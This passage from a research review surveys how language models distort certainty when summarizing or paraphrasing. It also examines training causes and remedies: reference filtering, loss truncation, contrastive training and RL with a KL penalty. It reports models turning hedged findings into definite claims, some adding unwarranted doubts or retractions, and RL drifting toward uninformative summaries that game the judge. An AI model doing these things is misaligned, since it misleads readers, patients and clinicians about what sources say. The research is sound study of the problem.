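Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call such a change certainty distortion. If $c(x)$ is the certainty that a text $x$ expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change between a source $x_o$ and a model's rewrite $x_M$ is

$$\delta(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) - c(x_o).$$

A positive $\delta$ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the source. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites with a nonzero $\delta$.

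Estimating $c$ is difficult. Older models that score one text at a time gave almost any confident sentence a score near the maximum. One of them scored a finding with the verb "suggested" at 0.997 and a version with "strongly support" at 0.999. Belem and colleagues therefore had a judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts side by side and rate which sounded more certain on a five-point scale. The prompt did not identify the source text. The judge rated every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted a pair as unchanged if each text was rated more certain once.

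To check the judge, 129 people rated 240 of the pairs. They agreed poorly with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25). The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 between a typical annotator's ratings and the average of the others'. The judge therefore matches general opinion at least as well as one person picked at random, but this is a weak test because people disagreed so much.

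The judge also raises some false alarms. In an earlier trial with a simpler prompt, it detected at least 91 of 100 deliberate changes in either direction, but it reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs meant to express equal certainty. Some of those pairs may have differed slightly, but a distortion rate near 13% could still be mostly false alarms.

### Rewriting single sentences

The main experiment used 397 findings from research papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for their uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the research findings as a *New York Times* journalist might and simplified the X-ray sentences.

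| Model | Research, paraphrased | Research, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

*Share of rewrites that expressed more or less certainty than the source.*

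In one research finding, the researchers wrote that their studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano kept that phrase in its news version, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini both opened with a claim of discovery. Some claims also became weaker. For example, Claude wrote that a cancer treatment "shows promise" when the original described its efficacy as "remarkable".

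Most of the changes were slight. If only the judge's "clearly" verdicts count, the rates for news rewriting fall to between 4.3% and 15.6%.

Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 strengthened research findings about as often as they weakened them. With X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano strengthened claims three times as often as it weakened them, while Llama 3.3 weakened claims more often than it strengthened them.

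A heavily hedged sentence has more room to become stronger than weaker, so a sample full of hedges could produce this imbalance by itself. Belem and colleagues therefore compared the most and least certain quarters of the research findings. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain findings, but the models weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Shorter rewrites lost more hedges, but shortening does not fully explain the imbalance either, because several models strengthened about half of their news rewrites even when the length stayed within one word of the source.

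The models' own opinions don't seem to explain these changes. Belem and colleagues asked the models how far they believed each research finding, and the answers had almost no relation to whether the models made it sound more or less certain. This may not hold for claims that a model has learned to resist. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of summaries of false or controversial claims, has a label for claims that the summary keeps but weakens.

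Journalists change certainty too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 30% of scientific findings became stronger when the media reported them. When they ran their own judge on the human-written news versions of the 397 findings, it flagged a change in 23.9%, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models. They warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the journalists had more context and different aims. The sample probably also favoured the journalists, since it contained only findings whose news version earlier annotators had rated as a close match. The gap is wide enough to suggest that the models did more than imitate the average science story, but little can be concluded from its size.

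### Rewriting a rewrite

Text often goes through a model more than once. A clinician might condense a note that a model drafted, and somebody else might later simplify the result for the patient. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output five times, and compared every version with the original sentence.

For research findings, nearly all the distortion came with the first paraphrase, but for X-ray sentences it kept growing with further paraphrases, almost entirely toward greater certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share of weakened sentences hardly changed and stayed under 15% for every model except Llama 3.3. In one chain of paraphrases, a statement that there "could be" tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) became a statement that they "may be present", and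 then that they were present.

If every paraphrase independently had a 20% chance of strengthening a sentence, 67% of sentences would be stronger after five paraphrases. The actual figure of 40% is lower, probably because half the sentences were confident to begin with. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many uncertainty markers per word as the research findings, so the models had more of them to remove. Belem and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the difference between the two domains. Once a paraphrase drops a hedge, later ones are unlikely to restore it, because they start from text that no longer contains it.

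### Larger models

The five models in the main experiment are fairly small or fairly old. Belem and colleagues also tested larger models from the same families as three of these on the two tasks below.

| Model | News: stronger | News: weaker | X-ray paraphrase: stronger | X-ray paraphrase: weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
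| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

On news, the share of findings that Claude strengthened or weakened fell from 75% for Haiku to 56% for Opus, but larger models were not consistently better on X-ray sentences. The two larger GPT models weakened more news findings than they strengthened. The judge is also a GPT model and might be biased towards them, though an older scoring model of a different kind ranked the GPT models in the same order.

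### Whole documents

Belem and colleagues then gave the five original models 500 full abstracts and the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge first had to match each claim in the rewrite with its counterpart in the source. It reported a change in certainty for 15% to 25% of the matched claims from abstracts and 2% to 5% of the matched sentences from X-ray reports. Claims from abstracts became stronger 3 to 11 times as often as they became weaker.

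These rates are much lower than those for single sentences, partly because most sentences in an X-ray report are plain observations, while half of the single sentences had uncertain wording. A report has about six sentences, so if the changes were independent, 11% to 26% of the reports would still contain at least one change. The document figures are also less certain because nobody has checked the matching judge against independent human ratings.

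Du, Lu and Qu (2026, *Possible or Definite?*) found far more distortion in clinical documents. They used a rule-based program to extract 9,184 findings from 1,200 hospital, radiology and pathology texts, along with the phrase that showed how certain each finding was, such as "possible" for a finding of pneumonia. They sorted these phrases into five levels of certainty, including "likely", "possible" and "unclear". Three models then summarized the texts for the next clinician or rewrote them for the patient.

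When given a plain request, the models dropped between 45% and 67% of the findings. Of the findings they kept, fewer than half stayed at the same level of certainty, about two in five became definite statements, and only 1% to 2% became more uncertain.

The gap between this and the 2% to 5% above comes largely from what each team counted. Belem and colleagues included every matched sentence, while Du and colleagues included only findings with a marker that a model could lose. Among the single X-ray sentences with uncertain wording, the models strengthened 25% to 30%, which is much closer to two in five. Du and colleagues' figures also cover more than hedges, since 35% of their findings are plain negatives such as "no pneumonia". Reviewers who checked 891 of the findings their program extracted judged 82% correct.

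### Asking the model to keep the hedges

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts, one on top of another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 64.3% to 41.9% on news rewriting and from 50.6% to 40.1% on paraphrasing.

Only the instruction about certainty corrected the models' bias towards stronger claims. When rewriting news, the models had strengthened findings 1.6 times as often as they weakened them, and the ratio reached 1.9 before that instruction was added. With the instruction, it was about 1 or lower. However, four in ten rewrites still changed the certainty of the source, and a balance between the two errors does little to help someone who reads only one summary.

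Du and colleagues tried a similar addition, telling the models to rely only on the source, add no diagnoses, and keep uncertain statements uncertain.

| Task | Prompt | Level kept | Became definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for clinicians | Plain | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary for clinicians | With the addition | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Rewrite for patients | Plain | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Rewrite for patients | With the addition | 43–48% | 34–40% |

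*Ranges across the three models, for findings that the output kept.*

The addition helped less with the versions for patients, who are also the readers least able to check them.

Models can mostly identify the levels they fail to preserve. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify single findings, it chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time. Yun and colleagues found much the same with spin, which models could identify but were still influenced by. A second pass that compares the hedges in a draft with those in the source might therefore work better than adding another instruction to the prompt, though neither team tested such a pass.

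### When models add doubt

Some requests lead models to add qualifications. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. A judge model then counted the qualifications that had no basis in the original paragraph.

| Text | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words, results paragraphs | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
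|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' originals | 0.04 | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |

*The last two columns cover all 77 paragraphs.*

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, sometimes replaced an author's conclusion with a statement that the evidence did not establish that conclusion. None of the models added such doubts when the prompt asked only for polishing. Asking Astra for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph produced about 80% as many unsupported qualifications as the prompt that mentioned peer review.

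Astra's changes were often scientifically correct. Two doctoral students compared some of them with the full papers. They agreed that 18 were retractions, and both judged 13 of those warranted and one unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. In a sample of 60 from three models, both students judged 36 redundant.

An author who asks for help with reviewers may welcome withdrawing a claim when that is warranted, but the same change in a summary would be unfaithful because it hides what the authors claimed. Liao and colleagues didn't test summaries, but GPT-5.4's tendency to weaken findings in news rewrites suggests that the problem may not be limited to revising papers. People can't safely predict what adding "be accurate" to a summary request will do, since Peters and Chin-Yee's version of that instruction made most models' conclusions broader.

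### Does a lower temperature help?

Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer overgeneralized conclusions at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. Belem and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which lower temperatures also reduced other kinds of distortion. But when they switched from ordinary random sampling to temperature 0, distortion of certainty rose by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes made claims stronger.

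Both results could be correct. Suppose a model is summarizing the third sentence of the trial report and gives "helps" a probability of 60% and "may help" 40%. Sampling at these probabilities drops the hedge in 60% of summaries. Temperature 0 drops it every time, but would keep it every time if the probabilities were reversed. A lower temperature would therefore make the model choose its more probable wording more often, and that wording could be cautious about a study's scope but confident where the source has a hedge. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two teams used different models and measures. For now, there is no good reason to expect a lower temperature to protect hedges.

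### Abstracts and full papers

A model's summary can also be too certain because of which part of a paper the model reads. Thelwall found bolder claims in abstracts than in discussions, using ratings of about 14,000 articles from eight journals. In six of the journals, the discussion had the lowest average rating for claim strength. The strongest claims were sometimes in the abstract and sometimes in the conclusion, so giving a model the conclusion as well as the abstract would not reliably make its summary more cautious.

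The model was given the whole article when it rated each section, so the experiment doesn't show what it would write from an abstract alone. The experiment also covers only one model and one publisher. But the risk is practical, because a paywall can limit a model to the abstract.

Abstracts may also be getting more confident. According to *SciZoom*, hedging words became about 23% less common in machine-learning papers after the release of ChatGPT, while assertive words stayed about as common. The researchers attribute the decline to writing with language models, which would be consistent with models dropping hedges when they paraphrase. But the timing alone can't establish that. Hedges were already becoming rarer in *Science* between 1997 and 2021, according to a count across 2,652 articles that Thelwall cites.

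## Why do models learn to add unsupported details, and does cleaner training data cure it?

Older summarizers learned by imitating reference summaries. When those references contain details that the source lacks, the usual training objective makes the model add such details too.

### What the training objective rewards

Fine-tuning minimizes the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the reference, averaged over all examples.

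Suppose 60% of the references in a dataset add a date that the document doesn't contain, and nothing in the document indicates which references will do so. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to adding a date. A reference with a date contributes a loss of $-\log q$, and one without contributes $-\log(1-q)$, so the average is

$$L(q) = -\left[0.6 \log q + 0.4 \log(1-q)\right].$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

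$$-\frac{0.6}{q} + \frac{0.4}{1-q} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 0.6(1-q) = 0.4q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.6.$$

The best the model can do is to match the share in the references.

| Probability of adding a date | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.77 | 1.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

A model that never added a date would be perfectly faithful on this point, and its loss would be infinite.

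Random sampling from these probabilities would reproduce the 60%. At temperature 0, every summary would contain an unsupported date, whereas none would if only 40% of the references had one. A habit found in slightly more than half of the references can therefore appear in every summary.

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, found an example in Cochrane, a collection of medical abstracts with summaries by experts. Some of the summaries include the phrase "The evidence is current to" and a date that isn't in the abstract. Models trained on them reproduced the phrase with wrong dates. The phrase is easy to predict, but once a model has written it, the model has to add a date that it can't get from the abstract.

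### How far do the references explain the errors?

Such references are also common outside XSum. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, read 300 headlines from Gigaword and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text. Gigaword is a dataset for the task of writing a headline from the first sentence of a news article. One headline announced a Microsoft upgrade for "Thursday", although the text mentioned no day.

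Cao and colleagues tested the effect of such references more directly. In an appendix to *Hallucinated but Factual!*, they divided XSum's training examples into about 50,000 clean and 150,000 possibly noisy ones, then trained models on sets of equal size with different shares of each. Models trained on noisier sets wrote summaries in which a smaller share of the names and numbers were true, according to the researchers' own classifier. Because the sets were the same size, the amount of data can't explain the difference.

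Imitation explains additions much better than it explains misstatements. Maynez and colleagues found that the journalists who wrote the reference summaries added details about as often as the systems did but misstated the article less than half as often, so the systems can't have learned most of their misstatements from those summaries.

Errors also persist when the references are cleaner. Marfurt and Henderson examined 250 summaries that BART had written after training on CNN/DailyMail, and 9.2% contained unsupported text. A little over half of the unsupported words were misstatements.

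### Drift and remembered associations

A second proposed cause is a mismatch between training and use. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each word from the earlier words of the reference summary. When it writes a summary, it continues from its own earlier words, including any mistakes. For example, if the model has written "Women on the pill, which acts on", the next words have to name a mechanism, but the sleeping-pill report doesn't contain one.

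Marfurt and Henderson's finding that only the first word of an unsupported phrase was hard to predict fits this account, but it doesn't show that errors spread through a whole summary. Ding and colleagues found that a sentence was hardly more likely to be unfaithful if the previous sentence was unfaithful, which is evidence against such spreading, at least in short summaries.

Models also fill gaps with associations from the rest of their training. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) gives an example in which the summarization model PEGASUS summarized an article about Americans who couldn't be safely evacuated from Yemen. Its summary named Ivan Watson, a CNN correspondent whom the article didn't mention. The researchers suggest that the model had linked Watson with Yemen because he appeared in other training articles about the country.

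Some of these associations are correct. In an example from *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021), BART's summary of an article about a football match named "Wayne Rooney" and gave the opponent as "Manchester City". The article supported neither "Wayne" nor the opponent. "Wayne" was correct, and BART had given it a probability of 0.92. The opponent was wrong, and BART had given the first token of "Manchester City" a probability of only 0.10.

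The best evidence for this cause comes from articles with altered names. *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models* (2024) describes a test in which researchers replaced a name in the source and checked whether the summary used the original or the replacement. Models trained on filtered references did better than most alternatives but still often wrote the original name. The filter had removed references with unsupported names, so the models probably weren't imitating such references. Cleaner references therefore can't be expected to remove this kind of error.

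### Filtering the references

The obvious remedy for noisy references is to remove them. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, did this with a simple rule:

1. Software finds every name in the reference summary.
2. If a name has no match in the article, the software deletes the sentence that contains it.
3. If no sentence is left, it removes the whole example from the training data.

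After this filtering, 98.2% of the names in BART's XSum summaries had a match in the article, up from 93.6%. ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's wording matches the reference, fell slightly, from 37.2 to 36.9. Before filtering, the model added the UK to its summary of a study on coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands, but it no longer did so afterward.

However, the rule doesn't check dates or numbers, so it would pass both the added election year in the Zac Goldsmith example and the 48 minutes in the sleeping-pill example. It also accepts partial matches, so "Nigel Goldsmith" would pass because "Goldsmith" appears in the article. Nan and colleagues tested both models only on articles whose reference summaries had passed the filter, which leaves out many of the articles where a model is most likely to add unsupported details.

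The filter must have left many references with unsupported text in the training data. It kept 66% of XSum's training examples, but Maynez and colleagues' annotators had found only 23% of XSum references free of unsupported text. If the training references resemble the ones the annotators checked, at least 65% of those the filter kept still contained unsupported text.

Stricter filters discard more data:

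| Test that a reference must pass | Dataset | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Names match the article (Nan and colleagues) | CNN/DailyMail | 99.9% |
| | XSum | 66% |
| Names, dates and numbers match (Flores and Cohan) | CNN/DailyMail | 65% |
| | XSum | 54% |
| | Cochrane | 7% |
| High score for consistency (SummFC) | CNN/DailyMail | 54% |
| | XSum | 58% |
| A model judges that the article entails it (*mFACE*) | XLSum, 45 languages | 28–69% |

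*For CNN/DailyMail, Nan and colleagues usually deleted single sentences and kept the example.*

*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) introduced SummFC, a filtered collection. Its filter kept a larger share of XSum than of CNN/DailyMail, although people find far more unsupported text in XSum, so the share a filter keeps is a poor measure of how clean the data was. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) reports that around 30% of CNN/DailyMail references have names or other entities not fully found in the article, close to the share that Flores and Cohan's filter removed.

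Losing data to filtering is worst where there was little to begin with. *mFACE* (2022) reports that filtering reduced the Scottish Gaelic examples from 1,313 to 557. Flores and Cohan's filter left 245 of 3,568 Cochrane examples.

### Keeping the rest of a bad reference

A reference summary with one unsupported date can still teach a model how to summarize. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, therefore kept such examples in the training data. They used a detector to find the words that the article didn't support and left those words out of the loss, so the model was no longer rewarded for predicting them.

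They trained three versions of BART on 50,000 XSum examples. The detector found errors in 74.0% of the summaries after ordinary training and in 61.4% after training with the unsupported words masked. This test favours the method, because the same detector had chosen the words to mask. But human ratings improved too. Seven crowdworkers judged each of 50 summaries per version, and the share of "factual" verdicts rose from 37.4% to 46.5% with masking, which is still less than half.

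Another way to save unsupported references is to revise them before training, as *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) describes. In the original references, 60.4% of the entities appeared in the source. Revision raised this to about 97%, compared with 92% to 96% for filtering. The revised references were shorter than the originals but covered more of the source's entities, 35% to 37% instead of 27%. However, the revising model can make its own mistakes, which the summarizer would then learn to imitate.

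### Dropping the most surprising examples

Filters need a way to detect unsupported text. Kang and Hashimoto proposed a cheaper signal, the loss itself. In their Gigaword sample, headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for headlines that followed from the text. Their method, loss truncation, has three steps:

1. Train the model on all the data in the ordinary way, so that the losses become informative.
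2. Keep a record of recent losses, and use it to estimate the cutoff above which a chosen share of examples falls.
3. Continue training, but ignore every example whose loss is above the cutoff.

The first step also lets the model learn grammar and style from the examples that training later drops. For Gigaword, Kang and Hashimoto set the share of examples to drop at 60%, well above the 35% of headlines that contained new facts.

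Crowdworkers rated how much of each headline's information the article contained. Headlines from loss truncation averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search, which looks for a highly probable whole sentence. The human headlines averaged less than the truncation headlines, at 3.63, because so many of them added facts. However, the 3.79 also depended on a second procedure, in which the software drew many candidate headlines and picked one from the most probable tenth, so the result doesn't show what truncation achieves alone. The combination also produced much less varied headlines than ordinary sampling did.

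The toy case shows that truncation should catch additions that are hard to predict but miss common, predictable ones. Once the model has learned to add a date 60% of the time, adding one has a loss of $-\log 0.6 \approx 0.51$, while leaving it out has a loss of $-\log 0.4 \approx 0.92$. On this decision alone, truncation would discard the *faithful* references. It usually avoids this mistake because the particular date is hard to guess. If 50 dates are equally likely, the date adds another $\log 50 \approx 3.9$ to the loss.

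Flores and Cohan's measurements mostly fit this. After one pass through the Cochrane data, unsupported entities had an average loss of 1.59, compared with 0.33 for supported ones. In XSum, unsupported entities had the lower average loss (0.95 against 1.35), though the difference was not statistically significant. XSum examples with and without unsupported entities had almost the same loss overall (0.049 and 0.043). *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) did find that models were generally less confident about unsupported words in XSum references throughout training. But a difference in average confidence may be too small for a single cutoff to separate good references from bad ones.

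Flores and Cohan also tried truncation based only on the loss of entities, and compared both versions with filtering:

| Training | Cochrane | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69% | 68% | 77% |
| Loss truncation | 43% | 59% | 73% |
| Loss truncation, entities only | 21% | 61% | 76% |
| Delete sentences with unsupported entities | 42% | 32% | 70% |
| Remove whole examples | 37% | 67% | 69% |

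*Share of summaries with at least one entity that software could not find in the source.*

No method did best on all three datasets. The 21% for Cochrane came with a fall in ROUGE-L from 44.7 to 21.8. A drop this large suggests that the summaries lost much more than unsupported details, although a lower score does not always mean a worse summary, because reproducing the references' unsupported details also raises ROUGE.

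The table is useful for comparing methods but not for estimating how often models err. Marfurt and Henderson found unsupported text in only 9.2% of BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries when people checked them, so the software probably counts many harmless mismatches. The test was also unfavourable to the remedies. Flores and Cohan started from a version of BART already trained on XSum, as did Goyal and Durrett, so the model had learned to add details before either team cleaned anything.

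### Training against corrupted summaries

Cleaning the training data gives a model better examples but no examples of what to avoid. Cao and Wang's method, *CLIFF*, trains a model on good and bad summaries of the same article together, an approach called contrastive training.

The good summaries are the reference and a paraphrase of it, made by translating it into German and back. Cao and Wang produced the bad ones in four ways:

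| Method | Result for a reference about an owl found in Flintshire |
|---|---|
| Swap in another name from the article | The owl was found in Bettisfield. |
| Blank out a name and let BART fill the gap without the article | It was found in a field in South Yorkshire. |
| Keep the start of the reference and let a summarizer finish it | It was found in Nottinghamshire. |
| Take the model's own summary if it had low confidence in a name or number | An injured golden owl was found in a former coal mine in Lancashire. |

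The model turns each summary into a list of numbers, and $s(a, b)$ measures how similar the lists for summaries $a$ and $b$ are, from −1 to 1. If $a$ and $b$ are two good summaries of the same article, the contrastive loss for the pair is

$$\ell(a, b) = -\log \frac{e^{s(a,b)/\tau}}{\sum_{z \neq a} e^{s(a,z)/\tau}},$$

where $z$ runs over all the other summaries of the article, good and bad, and $\tau$ is a constant that Cao and Wang set to 1. The loss for the article averages this over its pairs of good summaries. It is small when good summaries resemble each other and differ from the bad ones. Take one pair of good summaries with a similarity of 0.9, and one bad summary. If the bad summary is just as similar, the fraction is one half and the pair's loss is 0.69. If its similarity falls to −0.9, the loss falls to 0.15.

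This term doesn't replace the ordinary log loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$. Training minimizes the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}, \qquad \lambda = 1,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$ adds up the contrastive loss over all articles. The model is therefore still rewarded for imitating the additions in its references.

Three people compared the contrastive model's summaries of 100 articles from each dataset with those from ordinary training. When the bad summaries used in training were the model's own low-confidence ones, the contrastive summary was more factual in 31% of the XSum comparisons and less factual in 7%. On CNN/DailyMail, the figures were 20% and 2%. The remaining comparisons were ties. On XSum, the judges also rated the contrastive summary less informative in 13% of comparisons and more informative in 9%.

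The automatic scores changed much less. QuestEval, which checks a summary using questions about it and the article, rose from 33.09 to 33.35 on XSum and from 50.94 to 51.05 on CNN/DailyMail. Cao and Wang also tested a model from Goyal and Durrett's work, which Cao and Wang describe as trained only on examples without detected errors. It scored lower than ordinary training on both QuestEval (32.25) and ROUGE-L (30.35, compared with 37.14).

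The choice of bad summaries matters because planted errors may not resemble real ones. Goyal and Durrett trained error detectors on artificially corrupted summaries. The detectors were over 90% accurate on new examples of the same corruptions but only 51% to 54% accurate on real errors from XSum systems, where guessing gives 50%. A detector trained on 2,000 summaries in which people had marked the errors reached 79%. This may be why the model's own doubtful summaries were among Cao and Wang's most useful bad examples.

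### Do the gains come from copying?

Durmus and colleagues found more errors in summary sentences that copied less of the source. A remedy that makes a model copy more would therefore score better on faithfulness, even if the model were no better at paraphrasing.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, tested this by comparing systems at equal levels of copying. They sorted the training examples into four groups by the share of the reference's words that came from the source, and trained BART separately on each group. Crowdworkers then judged summaries of 200 articles from each model. On Gigaword, the results were:

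| References that the model learned from | Words taken from the source | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second group | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third group | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |

These four models give a curve of the faithfulness to expect at each level of copying. A remedy has to score above the curve to show that it does more than increase copying.

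| System | Words taken from the source | Judged faithful | Expected at that level of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Masking unsupported words | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Ladhak and colleagues' selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

*The last column is a straight-line estimate between the two nearest groups.*

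On Gigaword, loss truncation seems to improve faithfulness by almost four points, but a model trained on references with more copying would have done as well. On the second dataset, Wikihow, masking did beat models trained that way, and loss truncation again did not. The paper's tables give conflicting figures for ordinary training on Wikihow, so the Gigaword results are easier to interpret. Even there, with 200 summaries per system, gaps of one or two points could be chance.

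Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from copying, but their comparison doesn't fully establish this because references that copy more are also cleaner. A headline that adds "Thursday" contains a word missing from the source, which moves it towards the groups with less copying. The four models therefore differ in both how much they copy and how many unsupported additions they learned from. Ordinary training also fell 3.8 points below the curve and loss truncation only 0.6, so truncation may have helped beyond the extra copying. Even so, choosing references by word overlap is simpler than loss truncation and worked about as well.

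Summaries can be faithful without more copying, though. When people picked the least copied faithful summary from the four models' outputs for each Gigaword article, 98% of their choices were faithful, and only 63.6% of the words came from the source. This means at least one of the four models nearly always produced a faithful summary. The selector in the table is designed to make the same choice automatically, and its summaries copied less than those from ordinary training without being less faithful.

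The test didn't include contrastive training. Cao and Wang's annotators found that models trained this way often replaced a wrong name or number with the right one instead of just deleting it. That corrects the error, but a model can also get the right name by copying.

### What carries over to current models

General chat models don't learn to summarize by imitating a single collection such as XSum, so filtering XSum would do little for them. The derivation still applies wherever training uses the log loss, which includes pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. If the example summaries in fine-tuning contain unsupported details, the model will learn to add them, whether a journalist or another language model wrote the examples. Later training with rewards or preferences can change the probabilities, so the finished model may add unsupported details more or less often than its examples do.

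Even a few examples in a prompt can make a model add unsupported details again, as happened when Zhang and colleagues showed Instruct Davinci five XSum reference summaries. The model is old, but the result is a reason to check any sample summaries in a prompt against the documents they summarize.

Companies that fine-tune a model on their own archives could recreate XSum's problem. For instance, a clinician's note may include details that aren't in the transcript, because the clinician saw them during an examination or read them in the patient's file. A model trained on pairs of transcripts and notes would learn to add such findings. This might be one reason AI scribes describe examinations that never took place, although the tests of those products didn't investigate the cause.

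Later work uses preference optimization to train models against bad summaries, and *TrueBrief* creates those summaries by planting errors, much as *CLIFF* did. Goyal and Durrett's results with detectors suggest that a model trained to avoid planted errors may still make errors of its own.

Remembered associations are probably the hardest to remove with cleaner summaries, because they come from all the text the model was trained on. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that even GPT-5 often draws on outside knowledge. Its additions may be true more often than an older model's, but the source still doesn't support them.

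The experiments on filtering, truncation and contrastive training mostly used BART and PEGASUS, each fine-tuned on one dataset at a time. They are good evidence that bad references cause unsupported additions, but they don't measure how much a model that has also been through instruction tuning and preference training would improve with cleaner examples.

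## Can rewards and preference training make models more faithful?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on summaries it writes itself, whereas cleaner references only improve the examples it imitates. The reward can be a judge's score for how well the source supports each summary. This step needs no reference summaries, so it doesn't reward the model for copying unsupported details from them.

### What the training maximizes

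For a source $X$ and a summary $S$, the usual objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(X,S)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(S\mid X)}{p_0(S\mid X)}\right].$$

- $p_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters.
- $p_0$ is a fixed copy of the model from before this training.
- $r(X,S)$ is the reward, such as a judge's score for support.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over sources and over the summaries that $p_\theta$ writes for them.
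- $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away from $p_0$.

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the trained model shifts towards summaries that the starting model would rarely write.

Without this penalty, the model could earn a high reward with useless text, such as an empty summary, which makes no unsupported claims. The starting model would almost never write an empty summary, so the penalty for one is large.

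Combining the two averages shows what the best possible model looks like. Since

$$J(\theta) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(S\mid X)}{p_0(S\mid X)\,e^{r(X,S)/\beta}}\right],$$

the maximum comes when $p_\theta$ is proportional to the denominator:

$$p^*(S\mid X) = \frac{p_0(S\mid X)\,e^{r(X,S)/\beta}}{Z(X)},$$

where $Z(X)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model chooses between three summaries of the sleeping-pill trial, and the judge is slightly unsure about the good one. With invented numbers, the best model for each $\beta$ would be:

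| Summary | Reward | At the start | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pill may help older women with insomnia. | 0.7 | 40% | 57% | 86% | 67% | 9% |
| The pill helps older women with insomnia. | 0 | 59% | 41% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Researchers tested a pill. | 1 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 33% | 91% |

The model often still drops the hedge when $\beta$ is high. When $\beta$ is very low, it nearly always writes the uninformative sentence, because the judge was most confident about that sentence.

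### An entailment model as the judge

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) applied this recipe to XSum in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They first fine-tuned T5, a language model, on XSum in the ordinary way. The reward, given once at the end of each summary, was the log-probability a separate classifier assigned to the article entailing the summary.

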